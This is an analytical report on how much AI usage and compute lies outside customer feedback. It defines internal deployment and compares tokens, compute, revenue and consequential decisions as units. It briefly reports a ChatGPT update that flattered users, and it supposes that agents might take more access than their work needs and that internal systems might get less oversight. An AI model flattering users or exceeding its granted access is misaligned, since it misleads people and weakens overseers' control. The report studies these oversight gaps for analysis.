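# Estimating how much AI usage and compute lies outside customer feedback

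## Why anyone wants this number

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop large AI models and sell access to them. The models write software, search documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and people disagree about whether anyone will be able to control more capable successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a technical reason for worry in a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that developers grow these models more than they build them, and that making them reliable is very difficult.

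One reason for optimism is that customers do not want to pay for AI they cannot rely on, and developers depend on customers for income. The strength of this reason depends on how much AI work customers see. Customer feedback here means pressure on a developer from outside users who can complain, pay less or leave, and whose reaction the developer notices. This report estimates the share of AI usage, or of the computing power behind it, that lies outside such feedback.

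### The argument from paying customers

Developers sell their models in two main ways. A consumer app, such as ChatGPT, lets a person type a request and read the answer, either free or for a subscription. An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive output, usually at a price per unit of text. That company is often building its own product. For example, the design-software firm Figma has a tool that turns typed instructions into working prototypes using Anthropic's model, Claude (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*). Developers differ in which kind of customer they depend on. Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs* reports that businesses brought in 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, whereas Observer's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Charts Leaner A.I. Strategy* (2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of ChatGPT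 usage involves personal tasks.

In premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Customers want AI that does what they ask and nothing they would object to.
2. Customers who do not get it can switch to another developer.
3. Developers need the customers' money.
4. Developers therefore have to make their AI controllable.

Amodei has been making this case for years. He told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were enterprises that cared a lot about the model not doing "anything unpredictable". Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) paraphrased a later, stronger version, in which enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, and the world needs such models anyway to avoid disaster. On this view, customers are already paying for the property that would prevent a catastrophe. Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026,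 he told investors that the company had picked business customers because the choice was "synergistic with our focus on safety", according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*.

The evidence so far comes from a seller, but there is some from buyers too. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that the company's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. A product manager at GitLab, a software company, praised Claude for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors" in a comparison of code-writing models, but the praise appears in an Anthropic brochure and deserves the same skepticism as any testimonial.

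The demand for reliability ought to grow as customers move from chatbots to agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. In remarks reported in Constellation Research's *Anthropic CEO Amodei on where LLMs are headed, enterprise use cases, scaling*, Amodei observed that an agent may have to take thousands of actions to finish one job, so the error rate on each action has to be very low. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right will complete a thousand-step task without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets 99.99 per cent right will do so about 90 per cent of the time.

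Customers also switch suppliers. Kahn reports that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, used only OpenAI's models in its office software until it found that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better, and then switched to Claude for that work. Figma likewise chose Claude for its ability to write code. Price matters too, and an IBM executive told Kahn that a product built on Claude alone would probably have cost too much. Customers who leave over price or quality put pressure on a developer, but not necessarily to improve control.

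Anthropic's prospectus for its listing put revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) infers that the company's success depends on revenue outpacing its very large spending on chips and computing. Some customers have a lot of leverage because two of them supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. But money from investors can make up for lost revenue for quite a long time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates from the same prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in hand, so the company wants revenue but could survive a quarter in which angry customers spent less.

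The argument also assumes that customers can tell when something is wrong, which the list above leaves out. Customers quickly notice an invented citation or a program that crashes, but they may never have reason to complain about a model that behaves well only when it is likely to be checked. Some customer pressure also works against caution. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told a Stanford audience that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", but in the same talk she described the discomfort of telling customers to wait for a model they wanted at once (*Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, The Stanford Daily, 2026). Since its listing, Anthropic also has to satisfy shareholders, who expect profits (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026).

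So the argument has real support where the customer is a business, the fault is visible and a rival product exists.

### AI that no customer judges

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion applies only to AI whose output reaches a customer. People outside the developer cannot reject output they never see, and the developer cannot react to feedback that users cannot or do not give. AI that gets no customer feedback is found in three places.

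The largest body of AI usage and compute outside customer feedback is inside the developers themselves. Some of it is training, in which a computer adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output on the training material improves. No customer receives anything during this process. Some of it is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Customers pay for inference, but a developer also runs it for itself, to test models, generate material for further training and help its own staff. For example, an engineer at Anthropic might ask Claude to draft a change to the company's software, then read and correct the draft. Kahn reports that by late 2025 Claude was drafting most of Anthropic's own code this way. Claude Code, the programming tool that Anthropic now sells, began as a tool for employees, and the company commercialised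 it "only as an afterthought", according to Mint. Until then its only critics were employees, whose complaints a developer may well listen to, but who do not pay and cannot take their business to a competitor.

Such use is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. An estimate of usage needs a broader definition that includes staff use of models the company also sells, because those requests don't come from outside customers either.

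Stix and colleagues also explain why this part of AI use may matter more than its present size suggests. The most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and the work they can do there, especially AI research, is scarce and valuable. A company that is ahead could use its best model to get further ahead, and might cut back outside release to keep its lead. Some systems might then only ever be used internally. This is a forecast based on incentives, and they acknowledge how little outsiders know about current internal use. Anthropic's prospectus gives the forecast some support. As Mowshowitz reads the document, the core of the business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Customers would still buy the resulting products, but they would not see the many steps in which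 one model helped make the next.

The second place is government and classified work, where there is a customer, often a rich one, but secrecy limits feedback. Suppose an analyst in a defence ministry uses a model on a network with no internet connection to summarise a stack of reports, and notices that the summary leaves out a crucial paragraph. The analyst cannot send the developer the reports, and perhaps cannot even describe the task. Any feedback that does reach the developer will be too vague to act on.

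Governments may also want something different from what the argument assumes. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth $200 million. Early the next year the two fell out over whether the military could use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, the government blacklisted its technology, and the company went to court, as The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* recounts. OpenAI later took over the contract, according to Observer. The argument's premises about the customer all held in this case, since the Pentagon wanted AI that would do what it asked and was able to switch to another supplier. But the pressure on Anthropic was to remove limits, and AI that obeys its buyer, though controllable in one sense, may still be dangerous to everybody else.

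The third place is private machines. Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. These are called open-weight models, and running one on machines you own or rent is called self-hosting. A small law office might run such a model on a computer in its back room to sort clients' letters, because the letters must not leave the building. The office sends the developer no requests and pays it nothing. If the model misfiles a letter, the office may switch to a different one, and the developer will never know. Kahn notes that several Chinese companies have released powerful coding models for free, so self-hosting is an option for serious work as well as for hobbyists.

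What to count depends on the purpose, and some cases are hard to classify. A narrow count includes only usage or computing power with no outside user: the developer's own training, experiments, data generation and staff use. A broad count adds government and classified workloads and self-hosted open-weight models.

### Tokens and chips

The most direct way to measure a share of AI usage is to count tokens, the small pieces of text, code or image data that models read and write. Developers also bill API customers by the token. A short English word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is several. When an engineer pastes a long file into a model and gets back a three-line correction, nearly all the tokens are ones the model read, although the engineer wanted the correction.

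The other approach is to count the computing power, or compute, that the work uses. Serving compute is used to answer requests from outside users, whether or not they pay. Research compute is everything else a developer uses: final training runs, experiments, data generation and staff use. Research compute includes a good deal of inference as well as training, so counting all inference as customer use would overstate what customers see.

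Compute comes from specialised chips that differ in capacity, so adding up chip counts doesn't measure total compute. According to Kahn, Anthropic expected to have more than a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips by the end of 2025, and had announced that it would also use a million of Google's TPUs. To combine such figures, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, measured by its rated throughput in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind of calculation that is often accurate enough for AI work. A chip with twice the H100's rating counts as two. The rating is a chip's maximum throughput, so it doesn't show how busy the chip is. It also doesn't show whether the chip is working for a customer or for the developer's own researchers, which is what we need to know for the estimate.

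### What a large or a small share would mean

Let *u* be the share of AI work outside customer feedback. The argument from paying customers applies to at most 1 − *u* of AI work, and to less where customers fail to notice faults. If *u* is large, anyone relying on that argument needs another reason to be confident about the rest, such as regulation, outside inspection or the developer's own care.

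A large *u* would not show that the uncovered AI is unsafe. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept testing it internally instead of releasing it. The model had no customers during that period because the company was being cautious. In 2026 Anthropic also delayed its Mythos models because of the risk that people would use them for hacking. Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months through the delay, The Straits Times reports. Customer feedback can also improve internal use, since employees who work with the same model the company sells benefit from the fixes customers have forced it to make. A developer also has its own reasons not to want an agent that breaks its software.

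Outsiders can't easily tell how far these other protections go. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies run internal systems with less scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but they say no public evidence settles the matter.

A small *u* would not prove safety either, because a share of tokens or chips counts every token or chip equally. A few agents working on the code that trains the next model might use very little computing power compared with the millions of people asking a chatbot for recipes, but a fault in that code could end up in every product built on the new model.

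## Deciding what counts as outside customer feedback

To estimate *u*, an analyst first has to separate the AI work that customers can influence from the work they can't. The analyst should sort this work by workload, which is a body of work that chips or models do for one purpose, such as answering one bank's API requests or testing a new training method. Sorting by company is too coarse because the same developer answers customers' requests and runs private experiments. Sorting by model is also too coarse because employees often use the model that the company sells.

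### Three questions for any workload

For each workload, the analyst looks for someone outside the developer who uses the output, and asks three questions about that user.

1. Exit: can the user leave or refuse to pay?
2. Notice: does the developer learn of the user's reaction?
3. Loss: does the developer lose anything by ignoring it?

Suppose a hospital pays for a model that turns doctors' dictation into notes, and the model starts leaving out doses. The hospital can cancel at the end of the month, its complaint reaches the developer's support desk, and the developer will lose the fee if it does nothing, so all three conditions for customer feedback are met. If the hospital had signed for five years, it could complain but would have to keep paying. If it cancelled without giving a reason, the developer would know only that something had gone wrong. If it had downloaded the model for free,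 the developer could read the complaint and ignore it without losing a fee.

Customer feedback may also reach the AI developer through another company. A designer who dislikes the output of Figma's prototyping tool can complain to Figma, and Figma, which pays Anthropic for Claude, can complain to Anthropic or choose another model. This usage still counts as within customer feedback, although Anthropic may receive a less detailed complaint than the designer made.

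The narrow count includes workloads with no outside user. The broad count adds workloads that have an outside user but get a clear no to at least one of the questions. In practice, these are government and classified work and self-hosted open-weight models. If a workload's worst answer is a weak or partial yes, it goes into neither count.

| Workload | Exit | Notice | Loss | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
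| A person using a free chatbot | Yes, at any time | Yes, through ratings and usage data | A little: a possible subscriber | Neither |
| An engineer using her own company's model | No, though she can stop using a tool | Yes, often at once | Some of her working time | Narrow |
| A training experiment | No user | No user | No user | Narrow |
| A bank self-hosting an open-weight model | Yes | No, unless the bank reports a fault | No | Broad |
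| An open-weight model on a paid third-party host | Yes, by leaving the host | Partly, if the host reports or publishes usage | Partly: reputation and any licence fee | Neither, but listed separately |
| A defence ministry under a multi-year contract | Seldom before renewal | No, for classified work | Yes, the renewal | Broad |
| A company's recommender system | Yes, by using the service less | Yes, through clicks and viewing time | Yes, advertising or subscriptions | Neither |
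| An unreleased model | No outside user | From staff only | No sales to lose yet | Narrow |

Free users have no payment to withhold, but their feedback can still reach a developer and prompt a very quick response. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, had seen by Sunday from user feedback and other signals that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

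Customer feedback had also helped to cause the flattery. Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it, and OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. The company believes that these ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably made the flattery worse. So a workload can pass all three questions even if its users push the developer in a bad direction. The counts measure only how far customer pressure reaches, and an analyst has to judge separately whether that pressure does any good.

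A training run steered by customers' ratings stays in the narrow count, although one could argue that the ratings give customers a say in the run. The customers rated earlier answers, and they don't see what the model produces during the run, so they can't object to it.

Third-party hosting is a borderline case. A small software firm might pay a hosting company by the token to run a Chinese open-weight model. If the model performs badly, the firm can change models or hosts, so the host has a strong reason to care. The developer may see its model fall in a public usage ranking, or may lose a fee if it charges the host one. Because some customer pressure reaches the developer, the broad count excludes this workload, but an analyst should list it separately so that readers who think the pressure is negligible can add it.

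The defence ministry belongs in the broad count because of secrecy more than any difficulty in leaving its supplier. Even a government in a long contract can walk away, as the Pentagon did when it broke with Anthropic well before the end of a two-year contract. The ministry's press office, drafting announcements on an ordinary subscription, would get a yes on all three questions. But outsiders will rarely be able to separate the press office's use from the rest of the ministry's, so the broad count includes all government work and somewhat overstates how much lies outside customer feedback.

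A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a person sees, is harder to classify because the person may not know that a model is involved. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) treats such systems as an internal use of AI. It cites Elon Musk's statement that Grok, his company's model, would read every post and watch every video on his platform, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. By the three questions, however, these users give constant feedback, because the company measures what they watch and what they skip. This feedback shows what holds their attention, which may have little to do with whether anybody can control the model. If the same model read the same posts only to write a report for managers, the work would have no outside user and would go into the narrow count.

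### Whether staff are better critics than customers

An engineer who uses her own company's model is the hardest case to classify. She uses it for hours a day, understands how it works and can describe a fault precisely. If she dislikes how it edits her code, she can tell the people who trained it directly, while a customer has to fill in a form and wait. Internal use might therefore produce more feedback than customer use does, in which case a large narrow count would be no cause for concern.

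There is good evidence for this objection. In Every's *Transcript*, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, estimates that Anthropic's internal feedback channel for the tool gets a post about every five minutes. Her colleague Boris Cherny adds that the company's researchers use the tool and can improve whatever isn't working. Staff can also reject a product before customers see it. In Willison's (2026) interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Wu says that new features go first to employees and a few early customers, and that a feature is released publicly only if it keeps enough active users.

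Employees also notice problems more serious than inconveniences. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access until it had added safeguards. This is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, but it describes a developer giving up the use of a valuable tool because of problems it saw in-house. In the ChatGPT episode, too, some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, while the trial users were content.

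OpenAI launched the update anyway, giving the trial users' approval more weight than the testers' unease. It later called this decision wrong, and the testers had in fact judged the update better than the users did.

Staff can stop using a feature, as Wu's release test assumes, and that may lead the company to drop it, but they can't take their company's business to a rival. An engineer could resign over a fault, but that is a drastic way to report it, and her employer might think she left for another reason.

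Staff feedback also tests mainly whether the model is useful to the developer. A slow or clumsy tool will show up in a count of active users, but an agent that gets its work done by taking more access than it needs may not, because the people who benefit from the work have little reason to stop using it. Stix and colleagues argue that developers have weaker incentives to invest in safety and reliability for internal systems than for products, where a good reputation brings in customers. They have no measurements of how companies behave, and OpenAI's pause is a counterexample. But management chose to pause, and a company under more pressure from competitors might decide differently.

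Customers also want a model to stay the same, which staff may not care about. A bank that has built its fraud checks around one version will protest if an update changes the results. Kwon and Casper suggest that internal systems may change more continuously because no outside customer holds the developer to a fixed version. Employee feedback on one version may then be a poor guide to the version in use a few days later.

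Finally, people outside the company can't see staff feedback. When a public product has a fault, users, journalists and researchers can press the company to fix it, and Kwon and Casper observe that companies often respond. Internal faults don't get this attention unless the company publishes them, as OpenAI did some weeks after it restored access to its model. Outsiders can't tell how many similar episodes companies never published, or how many complaints a manager read and set aside.

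Much of the objection still holds. For faults that employees encounter in their own work, staff feedback is probably faster and better informed than customer feedback, especially when the company sells the same tool. The objection is much weaker where a fault helps the developer, or where fixing it would slow the company down in a race. It doesn't apply at all to work that no employee watches. Stix and colleagues point out that the users of an internal AI system may themselves be AI systems, possibly with no people among them. For example, when one model writes exercises for another and a third marks the answers, there may be no engineer to notice a fault and complain.

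The narrow count includes staff use because it covers all use that doesn't involve outside users, but an analyst should report staff use separately from training, experiments and data generation. Readers who trust a developer's employees to catch dangerous faults can then subtract it.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

An analyst looking for published figures on staff use will find that researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites two similar definitions. Meta's is limited to models available exclusively to its own personnel, while one from two policy researchers also allows access for a few outside experts. All of these definitions depend on who has access to the model.

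In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks" inside the developer, whether or not the company also sells it. These tasks materially shape the developer's research, development or core infrastructure. Examples include AI research, writing training data, testing models and maintaining the systems that run them. The researchers chose this definition because the exclusive definition leaves out models that do critical work inside a company and are also on sale. Most of the risks that concern them don't depend on whether outsiders can use the same model. They would call models used only internally "unreleased models" and study them as a related but separate problem.

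The choice of definition can greatly change an estimate. Suppose a hypothetical developer's models process 100 units of tokens in a month. Outside customers account for 60. The developer uses 20 to write training data, its engineers use 12 to write code for new models, and its lawyers, recruiters and marketing staff use 5. These 97 units all run on the model that the company sells. A research team uses the last 3 to run experiments with a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

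| What the analyst counts | Units out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Use of models exclusive to the developer | 3 |
| Privileged tasks on any model | 35 |
| All use without an outside user (the narrow count) | 40 |

The exclusive definition leaves out nearly everything that employees do with the released model. It also makes the estimate depend on release dates. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. On the day a model is released, all the staff's work with it drops out of the exclusive count, even if that work doesn't change. In the example, the count would fall from 3 units to zero.

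Counting privileged tasks avoids that problem but leaves out lawyers, recruiters and marketing staff. Their work has no outside customer either, and Pistillo includes human resources and legal work among the internal uses of AI. In a typical case from Willison's interview, Anthropic's marketing staff ask Claude to explain and demonstrate a product feature. If the model gets the feature wrong, a colleague may correct it, but no customer sees the exchange.

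Another problem with the definition that Charnock and colleagues propose is that it classifies models rather than uses. In the example, the model on sale also does privileged tasks, so it counts as internally deployed. Adding up all the tokens that internally deployed models process would therefore give 100 units out of 100, including every customer's request. The definition works for its intended purpose of deciding which models a developer should report on, but to measure a share of use, an analyst has to count only the privileged tasks.

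The narrow count therefore depends only on whether anyone outside uses the output, regardless of the release date or the task. Privileged tasks are still worth listing as a subset where the data allow it, since faults there can carry over into later models. Exclusive use is also worth listing, since it shows how much work depends on models whose abilities outsiders have been unable to examine.

Neither definition covers the computation used to train a model. Kwon and Casper, who use the exclusive definition, explicitly separate internal deployment from development, in which a system isn't yet doing useful work for the company. A developer's figure for internal deployment could therefore omit a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and an analyst would have to add that run before comparing the figure with the narrow count.

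## Choosing the unit: tokens, compute, revenue or consequential decisions

After sorting workloads by whether customers can influence them, an analyst needs a unit to add them up in. The choice can change *u* more than any error in the data. The candidates are tokens, compute, revenue and consequential decisions, which are actions by an AI system that change something people care about.

### Tokens

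Since developers already meter tokens for billing, they could meter their own staff's use in the same way.

But tokens differ a lot in how much computing they take to process. An output token usually takes more than an input token, because a model can read a whole request at once but has to run again for each token it writes. Cached tokens, which repeat text the model has recently read, take less than other input tokens because the provider can reuse stored results from the earlier reading. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), a newspaper report on a new model from the Chinese company ByteDance, gives the model's prices per million tokens as 6 yuan for input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output.

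Suppose an agent using this model works through a program in 20 steps, rereading the same 50,000-token file at each step, and writes 10,000 tokens in all. It processes just over a million tokens, nearly all of them cached. At ByteDance's prices the job costs 1.74 yuan, and the agent's writing makes up 1 per cent of the tokens but 17 per cent of the bill. Agents can therefore inflate a token count without doing much more work.

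The size of the model matters even more. HK01's *120萬億Token！中國AI正在「卷」死美國* (2026) lists output from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at $0.44 per million tokens and output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $25, which is 57 times as much. Prices include profit, so the gap in computing is probably smaller, but counting the two models' tokens as equal will still be misleading. According to the same commentary, a minute of generated video takes more than a million tokens, over 100 times as many as an ordinary text conversation.

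When Google announced in 2025 that it processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected that the number mostly reflected computing effort and had little to do with real usage or value. The number may not track computing effort closely either, because a rise in tokens from small models may involve little extra computing.

### What the published token totals include

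Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in October 2026 that the company's own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through APIs, more than four times the rate a year earlier. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports a wider Google total from May 2026 of over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month.

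ByteDance said in June 2026 that its Doubao models were handling 180 trillion tokens a day, and TechNode (2026) puts China's total that month above 500 trillion a day. Microsoft's October 2026 results, as reported in Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*, give revenue, user numbers and agent numbers for its AI business, but no token total.

| Total | Date | Tokens a day | What it covers | Are internal calls included? |
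|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's APIs | October 2026 | About 46 trillion | Use of Google's own models through APIs | Not stated, though Google presents the figure as customer demand |
| Google's AI products | May 2026 | Over 100 trillion | Consumer and developer products together | Not stated |
| ByteDance's Doubao | June 2026 | 180 trillion | The Doubao models, with no breakdown by user | Not stated |
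| China | June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | Processing by AI models nationwide | Not stated |

Google's API total is probably the closest to a count of outside use. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) described an earlier figure, 7 billion tokens a minute, as "direct API use", and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) cited the API total as evidence of demand from developers and enterprise customers. The 2026 call also put the previous quarter's rate at 16 billion a minute, or about 0.7 quadrillion a month. That is a little over a fifth of the wider total from May, so most of Google's tokens that spring came from its other products. Google did not say whether either total includes use by its own staff, so an engineer there who writes code with Gemini, the company's main model, might be counted in both or neither.

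The Chinese totals are harder to interpret. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) takes its figure from the National Data Administration, a government agency. For the same year, 证券时报 reports 1.9 quadrillion tokens for large models on China's public clouds, where businesses rent models and computing. If both sources count tokens the same way, more than nine-tenths of China's tokens were processed elsewhere. Free apps, companies' private systems and developers' internal use could account for much of the gap, but no published breakdown separates the three.

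Token counts for individual companies and for China as a whole may well not use the same method. CGTN (2026) reports 120 trillion tokens a day for Doubao in March 2026 and 140 trillion for all of China, which leaves only 20 trillion for everyone else. But 金 (2026), in *春節AI「全民公測」，DeepSeek V4壓軸算力通縮？*, cites outside estimates for the end of 2025 that already put Alibaba's Qwen at 32 trillion and Tencent's Yuanbao at 28 trillion. The same estimates put Doubao at 63 trillion, which brings the three companies to 123 trillion, more than the official national total of 100 trillion at the time.

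The jump from 140 trillion in late March to over 500 trillion in June is also suspicious, because Doubao grew by only half over roughly the same period. A change in what the authorities count would explain the jump at least as well as a boom elsewhere. Speakers at an official conference briefing in November 2026 were still using the March figure, according to 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026). Later that month, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026), the head of the National Data Administration promised better standards for metering and billing tokens.

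None of these totals gives the narrow count, because an analyst can't separate a developer's own calls from everyone else's. They do show roughly how much activity there is, but only Google's API figure is reasonably safe to treat as mostly use by people outside the company. Routing platforms, which forward requests to many developers' models, publish more detailed counts, but only of the requests they forward.

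### Compute

Compute includes work that token totals usually miss, especially training. It also reflects differences in model size, because a larger model uses more chips.

An analyst can measure compute as capacity rented, capacity assigned to jobs, or arithmetic performed. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 identical chips for a day, which gives it 24,000 chip-hours of capacity. If its engineers assign jobs to the chips for three-quarters of that time, it uses 18,000 chip-hours. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed during those jobs, they perform as much arithmetic as they would in 7,200 chip-hours at full speed. The three figures differ because of utilisation, the fraction of available capacity that does useful work.

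Most published figures are for capacity. 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) puts China's AI computing capacity at 2.45 million PFLOPS at the end of July 2026, where one PFLOPS is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. An H100 is rated at roughly one PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit. The report doesn't specify the precision, so the total could be equivalent to about 2.5 million H100s if it is for 16-bit arithmetic, or half that if it is for 8-bit. The figure can't be split between customers and researchers.

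Better software can also increase the number of tokens a chip produces. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes a system called Mooncake, in which one group of chips processes users' questions and another generates the answers. It handles 75 per cent more requests on the same hardware. If a developer adopted such a system for its customers, its customer tokens would rise while its split of compute stayed the same.

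Chip-hours or rented capacity usually work better than operations for estimating *u*, because researchers can't use a chip that sits half idle in case customers arrive. However, compute doesn't measure consequences, since a failed experiment may occupy a thousand chips for a week and affect nobody.

### Revenue

Revenue has the best data, because listed companies publish audited accounts every year and usually report sales every quarter. But it can't measure internal use. When an engineer asks her own company's model to fix a bug, nobody outside pays, so the request adds nothing to revenue. The narrow count is therefore always 0 per cent when measured in revenue, even for a developer that uses nearly all its chips internally.

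Measuring usage by revenue also gives almost no weight to free users, although they do give feedback. According to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), the Doubao app has more than 200 million daily users and earns less than a million yuan a day, or under 0.005 yuan per user.

A token estimate can have the same problem if it is derived from revenue. OhmyNews' *미국 '초고가 두뇌' vs. 중국 '초저가 인프라', 승자는 누구?* (2026), an opinion piece, puts Anthropic at 10 to 20 trillion tokens a day by dividing the company's estimated API revenue of about $103 million a day by a price per token. This estimate leaves out every token that Anthropic's own staff and training systems use, so it can't serve as the company's total when calculating *u*.

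Lower prices also distort revenue as a measure of AI use. ByteDance claims that its new model costs nearly 80 per cent less to use than Anthropic's best ones. If a customer moved work from Anthropic's models to ByteDance's, the revenue from that work would fall by nearly 80 per cent, even though the customer would rely on AI just as much.

Revenue shows how much money customers can withhold and which customers have the most leverage. Comparing revenue with compute spending can also hint at how much of a developer's computing covers its own cost.

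### Consequential decisions

People who worry about uncontrolled AI worry mainly about what it might do, so decisions are the unit closest to the risk. But nobody publishes a count of them, and there is no agreed definition of a decision, since a model makes some sort of choice with every token it writes.

A usable proxy would have to be something software can log automatically, and the analyst would have to define it the same way for customers and staff. The most general option is to count actions an agent takes with real permissions, such as deleting a file, sending a payment or changing a live database. Another is to count code changes merged into the main version of a program. A third is to count changes to a training pipeline, the software and data that produce the next model. Pipeline changes are far less frequent, but their effects can spread the furthest.

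Companies already publish figures that come near such a proxy. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google teams using the company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, shipped 35 per cent more code with 30 per cent fewer errors. This is internal use with real effects, but the figure is a percentage increase with no baseline, and it doesn't separate the model's code from the engineers'. Mint reports that Microsoft's Agent 365, a service for managing agents, has more than 50 million of them. An agent may do nothing for a month or change a thousand records in an afternoon, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of actions. The software that grants agents their permissions would be a good place to count those actions.

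Even a good log would be biased. One merged change may correct a spelling mistake while another switches off a security check, and a programmer can split one change into ten. Sorting actions into a few classes by how hard they are to reverse would help, though people would argue about the classes.

A log would also miss advice. A doctor who follows a model's bad suggestion can cause harm, but the model has taken no action to log. Most advice probably goes to outside users, and developers can see their own systems more easily than their customers'. A count based on developers' logs would therefore tend to overstate the share of decisions that lies outside customer feedback.

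### One developer, four answers

This example covers one day at a hypothetical developer with two models and 100,000 H100-equivalents, all assigned to jobs. Processing a trillion tokens in a day takes 2,500 H100-equivalents on the small model and 25,000 on the large one. The developer has no government customers and publishes no open-weight models, so the narrow and broad counts are the same.

Customers run 8 trillion tokens through the small model and 1 trillion through the large one. They pay an average of $0.25 per million tokens for the small model and $5 for the large one, and nobody uses either for free. The developer runs 0.8 trillion tokens through the large model to write training data and generate rollouts, which are a model's attempts at a task during training, produced for the developer to score. Its staff and their agents use another 0.2 trillion. The developer uses the remaining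 chips for training runs and experiments. The token total excludes the text used to train models.

To measure decisions, the analyst counts every action that changes a live system. Customers use the small model only to answer questions, but 0.3 trillion of their large-model tokens and all the staff's tokens go to agents that can take such actions. Each agent takes one such action per million tokens. Rollouts happen in sealed test environments and change nothing outside them.

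| Activity | Tokens (trillions) | H100-equivalents | Revenue | Consequential actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, small model | 8.0 | 20,000 | $2 million | 0 |
| Customers, large model | 1.0 | 25,000 | $5 million | 300,000 |
| Training data and rollouts | 0.8 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff and their agents | 0.2 | 5,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Training runs and experiments | 0 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share outside customer feedback** | **10%** | **55%** | **0%** | **40%** |

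The token share is low because customers send so much traffic to the small model, which uses little compute per token. If that traffic doubled and the developer bought chips to handle it, the share would fall to about 6 per cent by tokens and 46 per cent by compute, even though the company's internal use had not changed.

Each share also depends on how its unit is defined. If the chips that serve customers run at 30 per cent of their rated speed and the others at 40 per cent, the compute share measured in arithmetic operations is 62 per cent. The decision share is even more sensitive to definitions. If the analyst counts only changes to the code that trains the next model, the share is 100 per cent because customers make none of those changes.

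### Which unit to use

The right unit depends on the question. Compute is best for studying who controls a developer's resources, and whether customers or researchers would get the next thousand chips. Tokens are best for measuring how much reading and writing models do and for whom, preferably with large and small models counted separately. An analyst estimating exposure to harm needs to count consequential decisions, even if the only available proxy is a rough count of merged code. Revenue belongs in a separate calculation of how much pressure customers can put on a developer, because it cannot measure how much AI work they don't see.

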